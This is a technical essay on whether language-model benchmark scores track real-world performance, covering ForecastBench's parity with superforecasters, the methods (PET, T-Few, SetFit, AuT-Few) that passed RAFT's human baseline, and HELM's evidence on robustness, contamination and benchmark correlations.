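*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation put parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

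As with RAFT, the choice of points affects the date. A line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 alone reaches the superforecasters' score around June 2026, five months before the published date. Bastani and colleagues also projected the two kinds of question separately and got June 2026 for data series and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the combined one, probably because different models led on each kind and a good overall score requires doing well on both.

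Another problem was that the prompts for the market questions included the current market forecast, and several models had copied it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Part of the trend therefore measured how well models could copy an accurate answer. On a separate leaderboard without market forecasts, models were improving on these questions by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast.

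In July 2026 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the scores of several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. That was four months before the projected date and well inside the interval. On the data-series questions, AI systems had matched superforecasters in May, a month before the date projected for those questions. Seven forecasters on Metaculus had given a later date. In November 2025 their median for models to exceed superforecasters on the benchmark was May 2027, though exceeding them is somewhat harder than matching them.

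The July result is weaker than "parity" suggests. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with the systems being slightly worse than the superforecasters.

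The 2025 trend line gave nearly the right date for parity, but it was based on models with basic prompts and no access to news. The systems that reached parity used methods those models lacked. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Models with basic prompts might have taken longer to reach parity.

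### Good Judgment's objection

The company Good Judgment disputed the whole comparison. It provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main criticism is sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams have done better than individuals in experiments. Good Judgment also objected that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really data questions, and that the July announcement did not address the copying of market forecasts.

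The age of the human scores matters because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. ForecastBench had to link them through other models that answered some of the same questions as each, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this link becomes less reliable with time. RAFT's human scores are even older, but they don't have this problem because a model can still label the same texts that the crowd workers did.

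The median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters is a demanding standard for a single model, since a median is usually more accurate than a typical member of the crowd. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement called the comparison unfair for this reason. RAFT's majority vote of five workers raises its human baseline in a similar way. A system that equals the median is probably more accurate than most of the individuals, even if it hasn't matched a team that discusses its answers.

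Contests in which people and machines forecast over the same period avoid the problem of old human scores. Good Judgment noted in July 2026 that professional forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in every Metaculus quarterly contest so far, though these contests cover only short-term questions. In the same month, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that bots would match the best human forecasters in about six months. That estimate may have been too cautious, since several people in the field told the post's author that the figures behind such estimates understated recent progress, and a few top superforecasters were no longer confident that they could beat the bots.

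## How models passed RAFT's human baseline

The best published score on RAFT rose from 0.627 in September 2021 to 0.758 in May 2022. The rise came from few-shot fine-tuning, which the GPT-3 baseline had not used, and none of it came from a model larger than GPT-3. Schick and Schütze entered PET (pattern-exploiting training) in November 2021. In May 2022, Liu and colleagues entered T-Few, the first method to score higher than the crowd workers. SetFit (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*) scored slightly lower than the crowd workers with a much smaller model.

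### PET: one question in several wordings

PET uses a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. The developer writes a pattern that adds a blank to each text. For the adverse drug effects task, the pattern combines the sentence from the case report with the question "Is this sentence related to an adverse drug effect (ADE)?", followed by "Answer:" and the blank. The developer also picks a word for each label, here "yes" and "no". The model's probabilities for these two words, rescaled to sum to 1, are its probabilities for the labels. Fine-tuning on the 50 examples makes the right word more likely.

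Small changes in wording can change a model's score considerably, and 50 examples are too few to show which wording is best, so Schick and Schütze used several. For most RAFT tasks, they wrote four combinations of pattern and label words and fine-tuned three models on each, for 12 in total. They used these models to label the task's test texts, then trained a final classifier on those labels. RAFT's rules allow this use of the unlabelled test texts.

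Schick and Schütze had worked out the details of PET on three other datasets of news articles, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions. They wrote 23 patterns for each. The final classifier did better than the best single pattern, and four patterns worked nearly as well as all 23. Adding patterns made of random words did little harm, even when they outnumbered the sensible ones. Patterns in question-and-answer form did best, so Schick and Schütze used only that form on RAFT. Because they made these decisions using other datasets, PET stayed within the true few-shot setting.

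Banking77 needed a different approach, because its 77 labels have no natural one-word names and many have no labelled example. Schick and Schütze turned the task into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a given label fits a given query. They trained a first set of models on pairs of queries and labels, with one correct pair and four incorrect ones from each labelled example. For each label, they then took the two unlabelled queries that these models rated as the best fit and trained a second set of models on them, so that every label had some training data. PET scored 0.593 on the task, about twice GPT-3's 0.299 and close to the crowd's 0.607.

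On systematic review inclusion, the models gave every unlabelled paper the same answer. Schick and Schütze noticed this and found that 49 of the 50 labelled examples had the same label. They left the set-up unchanged because the models already classified the examples perfectly. PET scored 0.493, the same as always answering "not included".

PET averaged 0.696 using a model with 235 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 700 times as many. Schick and Schütze described PET as near-human on seven of the 11 tasks. More than half of the remaining gap between PET's average and the crowd's came from hate speech, where PET scored 0.483 and the crowd scored 0.722.

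### T-Few: adjusting a model that already follows prompts

T-Few starts from T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. T0's developers fine-tuned an existing language model, T5, on a large mixture of datasets, rewriting every example as a prompt with an answer in words. They wanted a model that could do new tasks from a prompt alone. T0 became public in October 2021, a month after RAFT's release, so researchers spent the months before T-Few passed the human baseline finding a good way to use it.

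Updating all 11 billion parameters for each task would be expensive and would leave the user with a separate full-sized model for every task. Liu and colleagues instead froze T0 and trained a few small vectors that rescale its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text. If *x* is a list of activations and *l* is a learned vector of the same length, the adjusted activations are

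$$l \odot x$$

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. With *x* = (4, 3, 5) and *l* = (1, 0, 2), the result is (4, 0, 10). The first activation is unchanged, the second is switched off and the third is doubled.

Liu and colleagues apply this in two places in each layer of the model. One is attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. Attention compares a set of queries *Q* with a set of keys *K* to decide how much weight each token gets, then uses these weights to average a set of values *V*. The other is the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. With the learned vectors, the two steps become

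$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q(l_k \odot K^{\top})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (l_{\text{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1 x))W_2$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of each key, softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are T0's frozen parameters, and γ is a fixed function. Every entry of $l_k$, $l_v$ and $l_{\text{ff}}$ starts at 1, so the model initially behaves exactly like T0. The vectors for one task contain about a million numbers (4.2 megabytes), roughly 0.01% of T0's size. In tests on a smaller version of T0, this method was more accurate than fine-tuning the whole model.

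T-Few chooses the label whose words the model finds most probable, and its training minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which makes the correct label more probable. If *y* is the correct label, made up of *T* tokens, this loss is

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* now stands for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the label's earlier tokens.

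The second, the unlikelihood loss, makes the incorrect labels less probable. For incorrect labels $\hat{y}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{y}^{(N)}$ with $T^{(n)}$ tokens each, it is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log\left(1 - p(\hat{y}^{(n)}_t \mid x, \hat{y}^{(n)}_{<t})\right)}{\sum_{n} T^{(n)}}$$

The third loss deals with labels of different lengths. Multiplying probabilities token by token favours short labels. Suppose a model gives each of a label's four tokens a probability of 0.5, and gives another label's only token a probability of 0.2. The longer label's total probability is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so the shorter one wins, although the model was more confident of every token in the longer one. Liu and colleagues therefore compare labels by *β*, the average log-probability per token, which is −0.69 for the longer label and −1.61 for the shorter. The third loss trains the model to win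 this comparison:

$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log\frac{e^{\beta(x,y)}}{e^{\beta(x,y)} + \sum_{n} e^{\beta(x,\hat{y}^{(n)})}}$$

The three losses are weighted equally, so there are no weights to tune. Leaving out the second and third reduced accuracy on a set of academic tasks from 72.4% to 68.3%.

Before any RAFT training, Liu and colleagues trained the vectors on the same mixture of datasets that T0 was trained on. They then trained on every RAFT task in the same way, for 1,000 steps with eight examples per step, so the model saw each of the 50 examples about 160 times. The only exception was Banking77, where they dropped the unlikelihood loss because 77 labels took too much memory, and listed all the labels in the prompt. Training took about half an hour per dataset on one graphics processor and cost about $2.

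The academic tasks also suggest where the improvement came from. T5, the model underlying T0, scored 49.6% with in-context learning. T0 scored 66.9% without any examples, about the same as GPT-3's 66.6% with examples, and T-Few scored 72.4%. Most of the gain over T5 therefore came from T0's earlier training on other tasks, and a smaller part from the new task's own examples. The academic tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story, differ from RAFT's, so the proportions may not be the same on RAFT. Still, these scores help explain why a projection from model size alone missed the crossing so badly.

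### SetFit: learning from pairs

Unlike PET and T-Few, SetFit doesn't need anyone to write prompts. It uses a sentence transformer, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

Training has two steps. The first adjusts the sentence transformer using pairs of labelled examples. A pair from the same class has a target similarity of 1, and a pair from different classes has a target of 0, so texts with the same label end up close together. Pairing makes more of a small dataset, since *K* examples give

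$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

different pairs, or 1,225 for RAFT's 50 examples. By default, SetFit samples 40 pairs per class. In the second step, the adjusted model converts the 50 examples into embeddings, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learns to predict the label from the embedding.

A first version of SetFit, with 110 million parameters, was on the leaderboard by November 2021 with a score of 0.669. In September 2022, a version with 355 million parameters scored 0.713, which was 0.017 above PET. This version was more than 30 times smaller than T-Few. SetFit uses no written instructions, so its score suggests that a model can do a fair part of RAFT from 50 examples alone.

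SetFit is also much easier to run. Tunstall and colleagues could not test the full T-Few because it needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. On other datasets, they compared the 110-million-parameter SetFit with a version of T-Few based on the three-billion-parameter T0. With eight examples per class, training took about 30 seconds for SetFit and 700 seconds for T-Few, and their average scores were similar (62.3 and 63.4). With 64 examples per class, SetFit averaged 75.3 and T-Few 70.3. The better choice may depend on how many texts the user is willing to label.

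### T-Few and the crowd, task by task

T-Few led the crowd workers on seven of the 11 tasks, according to the detailed results in Liu and colleagues' appendix.

| Task | PET | T-Few | Crowd workers | T-Few's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAI safety research | 0.638 | 0.736 | 0.609 | 0.127 |
| Terms of Service | 0.576 | 0.750 | 0.627 | 0.123 |
| Banking77 | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.607 | 0.088 |
| Systematic review inclusion | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.040 |
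| Overruling | 0.908 | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.033 |
| OneStopEnglish | 0.646 | 0.676 | 0.646 | 0.030 |
| Semiconductor org types | 0.816 | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.007 |
| Twitter complaints | 0.824 | 0.879 | 0.897 | −0.018 |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | 0.857 | 0.833 | 0.857 | −0.024 |
| ADE Corpus V2 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.830 | −0.026 |
| TweetEval Hate | 0.483 | 0.586 | 0.722 | −0.136 |
| Average | 0.696 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.023 |

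T-Few's two largest leads over the crowd workers are on AI safety papers and terms of service, where the workers lacked the relevant expertise. These two leads add up to 0.250, slightly more than T-Few's net lead of 0.244 across all 11 tasks. On the other nine tasks, T-Few and the crowd workers both average 0.761.

Dropping a winner's best results can easily produce a tie, so the reason for excluding tasks shouldn't depend on T-Few's scores. Alex and colleagues gave such a reason in 2021, when they marked four tasks as needing specialist knowledge: AI safety papers, terms of service, Overruling and adverse drug effects. Without those four, T-Few averages 0.727 and the crowd 0.729. If hate speech, the crowd's best result against T-Few, is excluded along with only AI safety papers and terms of service, T-Few leads by 0.016. But there is less reason to discount the crowd's score on hate speech,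 because Alex and colleagues did not mark it as specialist work.

T-Few's lead on Banking77 may come largely from how macro F1 behaves on small samples. The crowd labelled only 100 queries, which would leave about 21 of the 77 classes with no queries if all classes were equally common. Each absent class that the crowd chose would normally enter the average with an F1 of 0. If mistakes were spread evenly, a crowd that was right on 70% of the queries would score about 0.70 on thousands of queries but only about 0.60 on 100. The crowd actually scored 0.607, so it might have matched T-Few's 0.695 on the full test set. That would raise the human average to about 0.744 and reduce T-Few's overall lead to 0.014.

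On systematic review inclusion, T-Few scored 0.508, only 0.015 more than a program that always answers "not included". As with the crowd's score on this task, models that screen papers very differently could get the same score. A model that found one of the roughly 60 relevant papers and rejected everything else would score about 0.51, and so would one that found 50 of them and wrongly included about 530 other papers.

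T-Few failed most clearly on hate speech. It scored 0.136 below the crowd, a gap too large to blame on the crowd's small sample. GPT-3 and the smaller SetFit also did badly, scoring 0.526 and 0.532. One possible reason is that 50 examples are too few to teach a model to distinguish hatred of immigrants or women, which the task counts as hate speech, from other abuse.

### Was it "super-human"?

Liu and colleagues wrote that T-Few had attained "super-human performance for the first time" on RAFT. This was correct in the narrow sense that its score was higher than the benchmark's human baseline. But the lead was small enough that giving the crowd a different sample of texts could have reversed it. The lead also came from tasks that an employer wouldn't normally give to crowd workers. T-Few scored 0.750 on terms of service, so it was probably better than laypeople at spotting unfair clauses,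 but this is little evidence of whether it was as good as a lawyer's assistant.

The term "super-human" also obscures how uneven the results were. The larger SetFit model beat the crowd on seven of the 11 tasks, as many as T-Few did, so it would also count as "super-human" if models were judged by the number of tasks on which they beat the crowd. But its average score was below the crowd's.

In T-Few's favour, it was competing with the majority vote of five people rather than a single worker, and its developers used almost the same recipe throughout. A user who knew the task could have written better prompts or added a web search. On average, T-Few was about as good as a small crowd of non-specialists, but it was clearly worse at recognising hate speech. Its results were still a large improvement on GPT-3's from eight months earlier.

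### Later scores and the end of the leaderboard

By 5 September 2022, three entries were above the human baseline. The top entry, listed as Yiwise, scored 0.768, according to Tunstall and colleagues, whose table does not give its model size.

The next advance, *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Aly, Shi and colleagues, 2023), built on T-Few. It first tested how much prompts matter in fine-tuning T0. General instructions such as "Given ..., the answer is ..." averaged 64.0 across 12 datasets, and handwritten, task-specific ones averaged 64.2. The words used for the labels mattered more, and picking the best single set for each dataset raised the average to 66.2.

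Their method, AuT-Few, therefore takes its instructions from T0's training prompts and concentrates on finding good label words. It generates two sets of candidates and compares them with the dataset's own label names, choosing by F1 score on the labelled examples and by the probability the model assigns to each set on the unlabelled test texts.

| Entry | Date | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
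| GPT-3 | September 2021 | 175 billion | 0.627 |
| SetFit, smaller version | By November 2021 | 110 million | 0.669 |
| PET | November 2021 | 235 million | 0.696 |
| T-Few | May 2022 | 11 billion | 0.758 |
| SetFit, larger version | By September 2022 | 355 million | 0.713 |
| Yiwise | By September 2022 | Not given | 0.768 |
| AuT-Few, automatic prompts | By October 2023 | Not given | 0.747 |
| AuT-Few, handwritten prompts | By October 2023 | Not given | 0.773 |

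AuT-Few scored 0.747 with automatic prompts, so a system could pass the human baseline without handwritten prompts. Aly and colleagues called it the best-ranking method on RAFT because it had the best average rank across the 11 tasks, although T-Few had a higher average score. With handwritten prompts, AuT-Few scored 0.773 and was first on the leaderboard in October 2023.

The record score rose by 0.131 in the eight months to May 2022, but by only 0.015 in the following 17 months. Errors in RAFT's labels may have left less room for improvement, or developers may have lost interest once a model had passed the human score, but the leaderboard scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

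The leaderboard has been broken since at least 2024, and Hugging Face's *Ought* page still showed a "Runtime error" for it in June 2026. Other lists are incomplete. In November 2025, HyperAI's *Few Shot Text Classification On Raft* ranked T-Few first and omitted Yiwise and AuT-Few, so a reader would think the record was 0.758.

Withheld test labels were an obstacle even while the leaderboard worked. *Efficiency Pentathlon* (2023), which compared the speed and energy use of language models, used only one RAFT task, adverse drug effects. It measured efficiency directly but copied the F1 scores from Alex and colleagues because the test labels weren't available.

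Developers can now score newer models only on the nine tasks with public labels. The crowd averages 0.703 on those tasks, so comparing a nine-task score with the usual 0.735 baseline would make a model look worse than it is. T-Few averages 0.732 on the nine tasks, below the full baseline but above the crowd's score on the same tasks.

Comparing scores on different measures could mislead even more. Tunstall and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, called their RAFT scores "accuracy", though they are macro F1 scores. A reader might therefore compare them with a newer model's accuracy, which can be far higher than its macro F1 on tasks with a rare class.

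## Whether academic benchmark scores track applied classification

With RAFT's leaderboard closed, anyone who wants to know how well a new model would classify their texts mostly has to rely on its scores on other tests, such as exam questions and reading comprehension. Those scores might help an employer choose the best of several models, or judge whether the best one is good enough to take over the work. A benchmark that ranks models correctly can still be a poor guide to whether the best one is good enough, because the test may be much easier than the job.

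### RAFT and academic tests on the same models

The most direct evidence about choosing between models comes from Stanford University's HELM project. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models on 42 tests under the same conditions. RAFT was one of the 16 core tests, most of which were academic benchmarks. Before HELM, the average model had been tried on only 17.9% of the core tests, so there were few scores to compare across models.

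OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, was the most accurate model overall. It won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models on the core tests. But on RAFT, it did worse than GPT-J, which has only six billion parameters.

The table covers the eight models whose RAFT scores Liang and colleagues discuss. The ranks are among these eight, and tied models share the average rank.

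| Model | Place among all 30 models | RAFT accuracy | Overall rank | RAFT rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 1st | 66.7% | 1 | 7 |
| Anthropic-LM | 3rd | 50.8% | 2 | 8 |
| Cohere xlarge | 4th or 5th | 78–80% | 4 | 4 |
| GLM | 4th to 8th | 85.8% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 4th to 8th | 67.5% | 4 | 6 |
| J1-Jumbo | 9th or 10th | 78–80% | 6 | 4 |
| J1-Grande | Below 10th | 80.0% | 7.5 | 2 |
| GPT-J | Below 10th | 78–80% | 7.5 | 4 |

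A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If *x* is a model's overall rank and *y* its RAFT rank, and both average 4.5, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum (x-4.5)(y-4.5)}{\sqrt{\sum (x-4.5)^2 \sum (y-4.5)^2}} = \frac{-26}{\sqrt{39.5 \times 40}} \approx -0.65$$

Among these eight models, those that did better overall tended to do worse on RAFT. But Liang and colleagues mentioned several of them because their scores were surprising, so the figure probably exaggerates how much overall and RAFT performance diverge across all 30 models.

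HELM's version of RAFT also gave models five examples instead of the original 50 and measured accuracy instead of macro F1. Because Ought withheld the test labels, Liang and colleagues probably tested the models on some of the 50 public examples. The three scores they give for single tasks (97.5%, 62.5% and 40.8%) all fit a test of 40 texts run three times. With so few texts per task, the standard error of an 11-task average is about two points, too small to explain the gaps in the table.

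On systematic review inclusion, several models scored 97.5%, or 39 out of 40. Only one of the 50 public examples is a relevant paper, so a model could get that score by rejecting every paper. text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%, so it got about 24 of the 40 papers wrong. At most one of those was a relevant paper that it rejected, and the rest were irrelevant papers that it accepted. A review team might prefer that to a model that rejects everything. But even with 97.5% on this task, text-davinci-002 would have averaged only about 72% on RAFT, so its low rank has other causes too.

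### Correlations across 29 models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used a later release of HELM's data to calculate the correlation between every pair of 27 tests across 29 models. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Test | What the model does | Correlation with RAFT |
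|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Answers search queries from a Wikipedia passage | 0.87 |
| BoolQ | Answers yes-or-no questions from search queries | 0.85 |
| HellaSwag | Picks the right ending for a passage | 0.84 |
| MMLU | Answers exam questions | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | Solves school mathematics problems | 0.71 |
| CivilComments | Detects toxic comments | 0.67 |
| The Pile | Predicts the next token in varied texts | 0.65 |
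| IMDB | Sorts film reviews into positive and negative | 0.47 |
| LSAT | Answers reasoning questions for law-school applicants | 0.28 |

RAFT's average correlation with the other 26 tests was 0.67, compared with an average of 0.56 across all pairs of tests, so a model's general ability was a fairly good predictor of its RAFT score. The two other classification tests, CivilComments and IMDB, correlated less with RAFT than several question-answering tests did. The best proxy for an employer's own classification task may therefore not be another classification test.

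A correlation of 0.80 still leaves considerable room for error. If RAFT scores vary across models with a standard deviation of ten points, predicting them from MMLU with a straight line reduces the typical error only to six. The 29 models also ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, and it is easy to predict that the largest will beat the smallest. An employer usually chooses among a few strong models with similar scores. If the spread of MMLU scores among her candidates is a fraction *u* of the spread in the full group, and the relationship is otherwise the same, a correlation of *r* becomes

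$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.80 and half the spread, the correlation falls to about 0.55.

These correlations are hard to reconcile with HELM's original results. In the original paper, text-davinci-002 and Anthropic-LM had the two highest MMLU scores but did poorly on RAFT, which would make a correlation of 0.80 very unlikely. The later data left out GLM and added newer models, and some RAFT scores probably changed between releases. The correlations are better evidence because they cover a whole group of models, but the conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on their exact values.

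Burnell and colleagues also found three underlying abilities, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, that together explained 82% of the variation in scores. RAFT depended mostly on comprehension, somewhat on reasoning and very little on language modelling. The statistical fit was rather poor, as one would expect with only 29 models.

The weak link to language modelling matters for projections based on loss, such as Finnveden's. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be worse at predicting text but better at reasoning. Liang and colleagues likewise found that, across model families, a model's error in predicting The Pile was a poor guide to its accuracy on other tests. Finnveden's curves avoided much of this problem because he fitted them to models from one family.

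Later results also suggest that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but that the best model varies by benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes another analysis in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues tested a newer group of models in 2023. GPT-4 came first overall, but Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) was best at answering factual questions from memory, and Palmyra X V3 (72 billion) was best at translation. HELM Lite dropped RAFT, so it can't show whether the link between RAFT and general ability held for these models.

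The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about classifiers that detect machine-written text. It compares different tests of one applied task, so it doesn't directly measure how well general benchmarks predict applied results. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the ranking of detectors changed substantially with the kind of text and the choice of score. If tests of the same task can rank detectors differently, a general benchmark is unlikely to show which of two closely matched models is better at an applied task.

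### Short, clean and familiar texts

A benchmark can overstate how well a model would perform at a job, and so how ready it is for the work, by using easier texts than the job does. SuperGLUE's texts are mostly short, for example, and a benchmark's texts may also be tidier than an employer's.

HELM (Liang et al.) measured part of this effect by making small changes to each text, such as adding typing errors, and scoring each model by its worst result across the versions. On RAFT, GLM lost 3.3 points and J1-Grande nearly ten. Other changes, such as altering the dialect, made little difference to most models but reduced text-davinci-002's accuracy from 66.7% to 40.0%.

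Edits that change the correct label can lower accuracy more than edits that leave it the same. People had edited some IMDB film reviews so that the correct label changed. GLM's accuracy fell from 95.6% on the original reviews to 86.9% when the test included these edits, whereas typing errors and similar changes lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points. This suggests that GLM sometimes classified reviews by words that usually go with praise or criticism rather than by what the reviewer meant.

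Short texts can make a task harder. *TSM-Bench* (2026) tests whether detectors can recognise machine-written text in realistic Wikipedia editing. Trained detectors averaged only 65.1% on single sentences that a model had rewritten. They did considerably better on the other editing tasks, partly because a single sentence contains little evidence for a detector to use.

The same benchmark shows how far a score can fall between a convenient test and a realistic one. A detector trained and tested on generic machine-written text scored between 92.8% and 100%. On the Wikipedia tasks, a detector trained on generic text never scored above 73.3%. But when the researchers trained the detector on English examples of the editing tasks, it averaged 89.7% across the realistic and generic tests. So the method could work on the realistic tasks, but it needed relevant training examples, which the high generic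 scores did not reveal.

Other studies of detectors found drops of similar size. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a classifier's F1 score fell from 96.94 on its training dataset to 67.23 on a more varied one. Classifiers trained on the varied dataset scored between 78.05 and 82.84 on the narrower one, about the same as on the varied dataset itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text from unfamiliar models. Their average macro F1 ranged from 43.3% to 81.1%, depending on the kind of text.

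All of these detectors learned from large training sets, so they could have picked up quirks of a particular dataset. A language model given 50 examples has less chance to do so, and its scores may fall less. These studies don't test that, so the drops suggest that few-shot scores could fall too, but not by how much.

### Extra labelled data and leaked answers

According to Alex and colleagues, Perez and colleagues argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that most benchmarks had overestimated few-shot methods because developers could use extra labelled texts to choose models and settings. A prompt chosen this way may be good, but a user with only 50 labelled texts couldn't have identified it.

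The size of the error depends on how much scores vary between prompts. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts whose true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. The best prompt will on average score about 5.6 points above the average prompt, and the benchmark score will include that advantage.

HELM's results show how much scores can depend on the choice of examples and the question format. Liang and colleagues ran each test with three different sets of examples. For 24 of 28 models, the gap between the best and worst set was typically under three points, but on NaturalQuestions GPT-3 scored 0.376 with one set and 0.636 with another. Question format sometimes mattered even more. On HellaSwag, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% with each possible ending presented separately and 30.2% with all of them presented together.

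HELM used simple, generic prompts for every model, so no model benefited from heavy tuning, but a model can look worse than it would with a careful user's prompts. Prompt format can also affect the choice between models. On a set of science questions, OPT and Anthropic-LM scored within three points of each other when each answer was presented separately, but Anthropic-LM led by almost 39 points when all the answers were presented together.

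A score can also be too high because the model saw the test answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the test answers and is right on a share *a* of the rest. Its score is

$$c + (1-c)a$$

A model that would normally get 70% right scores 76% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. Developers could also cheat when a benchmark's answers are public. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained models on all ten HELM Lite test sets.

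Outsiders usually can't measure contamination, because most developers don't publish their training data. Liang and colleagues could flag only the cases developers had disclosed. RAFT is also at risk, since most of its test labels are public.

### Wrong labels, averages and saturation

Wrong labels usually make a good model look worse. On a task with two classes, if a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random and the model is truly right with probability *a*, its measured accuracy is

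$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time scores 94.1%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The measured gap between them is about 17 points, while the true gap is 19.

A model can have a good average score and still be nearly useless on one task. OPT was among HELM's ten most accurate models overall, but it got about 50% on CivilComments, no better than guessing. T-Few likewise did poorly on RAFT's systematic review inclusion and hate speech tasks, which its average doesn't show. An employer who needs only one of these tasks would learn more from the score on that task than from the average.

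Even the score for one task can average over kinds of text on which a model's accuracy differs. Anthropic-LM's overall accuracy on toxic-comment detection was 61.0%, but it was 62.8% on comments that mentioned Christians and 54.7% on comments that mentioned Muslims. A company that moderates an online forum would want to know about that gap before relying on the overall figure.

A benchmark becomes saturated when most strong models score close to the maximum. Nine of HELM's 30 models were at about 95% on IMDB, including one with only 7.5 billion parameters. An employer can learn almost nothing about which model is better from small differences at that level, which may partly explain why IMDB had such a low correlation with RAFT. Saturation also hides weaknesses, and the edited reviews revealed some that the original ones no longer could. It hides further progress too, so a forecaster who relied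 on IMDB might think that models had stopped improving.

Easy texts, extra labelled data and leaked answers usually make a model look more ready for applied classification than it is, while wrong labels and generic prompts usually make it look less ready. The sizes of these errors vary too much between tasks for a fixed adjustment to correct benchmark scores.

### Would better scores lead to economic use?

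Even a benchmark that measured accuracy perfectly might be a poor guide to when employers would use a model. Finnveden and a researcher in language processing discussed this at length in the comments under Finnveden's 2020 projection.

The researcher argued that other things often matter more than accuracy. People who make decisions at work may also have to help write the rules, explain how they applied them and answer for mistakes. When a machine does the work, responsibility falls on whoever built or operates it, and they may demand higher reliability than they would from an employee. In software, one wrong output can also cause a series of failures in the programs that depend on it.

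If this is right, when a model matches people on a benchmark may not matter much. Some uses would need near-perfect accuracy, the range where projected curves are least reliable. For others, models might already be accurate enough but not be adopted until software improves or rules about responsibility become clearer.

Finnveden accepted the point about judges and similar decision-makers but doubted that it applied to most work, because businesses have automated a great deal with machines that can't be held responsible. He thought people might want somewhat, but not drastically, higher reliability from a model because its reasoning is harder to inspect. A self-driving car needs extreme reliability because it can kill someone, but he thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be fine for many other tasks. At an error rate of 0.3%, someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong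 item about once a year.

For literature screening, whether a 1% error rate is tolerable depends on the kind of error. At that rate, a model makes ten mistakes in 1,000 abstracts. If all ten are irrelevant papers that it lets through, a person can remove them in a few minutes. But the review loses a third of its evidence if the model instead rejects ten of the only 30 relevant papers.

Few-shot models in 2022 were also far from a 1% error rate on RAFT. GLM, the best in HELM's original results, misclassified 14.2% of texts. But the crowd workers made many mistakes too, and employers pay for such work anyway, so a 1% limit may be stricter than the standard employers apply to people.

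Finnveden and the researcher also disagreed about how benchmark questions compare with ordinary ones. Finnveden guessed that a score of 90% on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use, because benchmark creators often select difficult or ambiguous questions. The researcher replied that creators mainly want tests that are easy to run and leave room for steady progress. Models with high scores on some well-known tests gave inconsistent answers to easy questions within minutes of someone trying them out.

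Later evidence mostly favours the researcher on this point. The detectors in *TSM-Bench* did much worse on realistic tasks than on generic ones, and GLM did worse on the edited film reviews. But the detectors were specially trained, and the people who edited the reviews may have made them harder than ordinary ones, so neither result rules out Finnveden's guess for few-shot models on routine texts.

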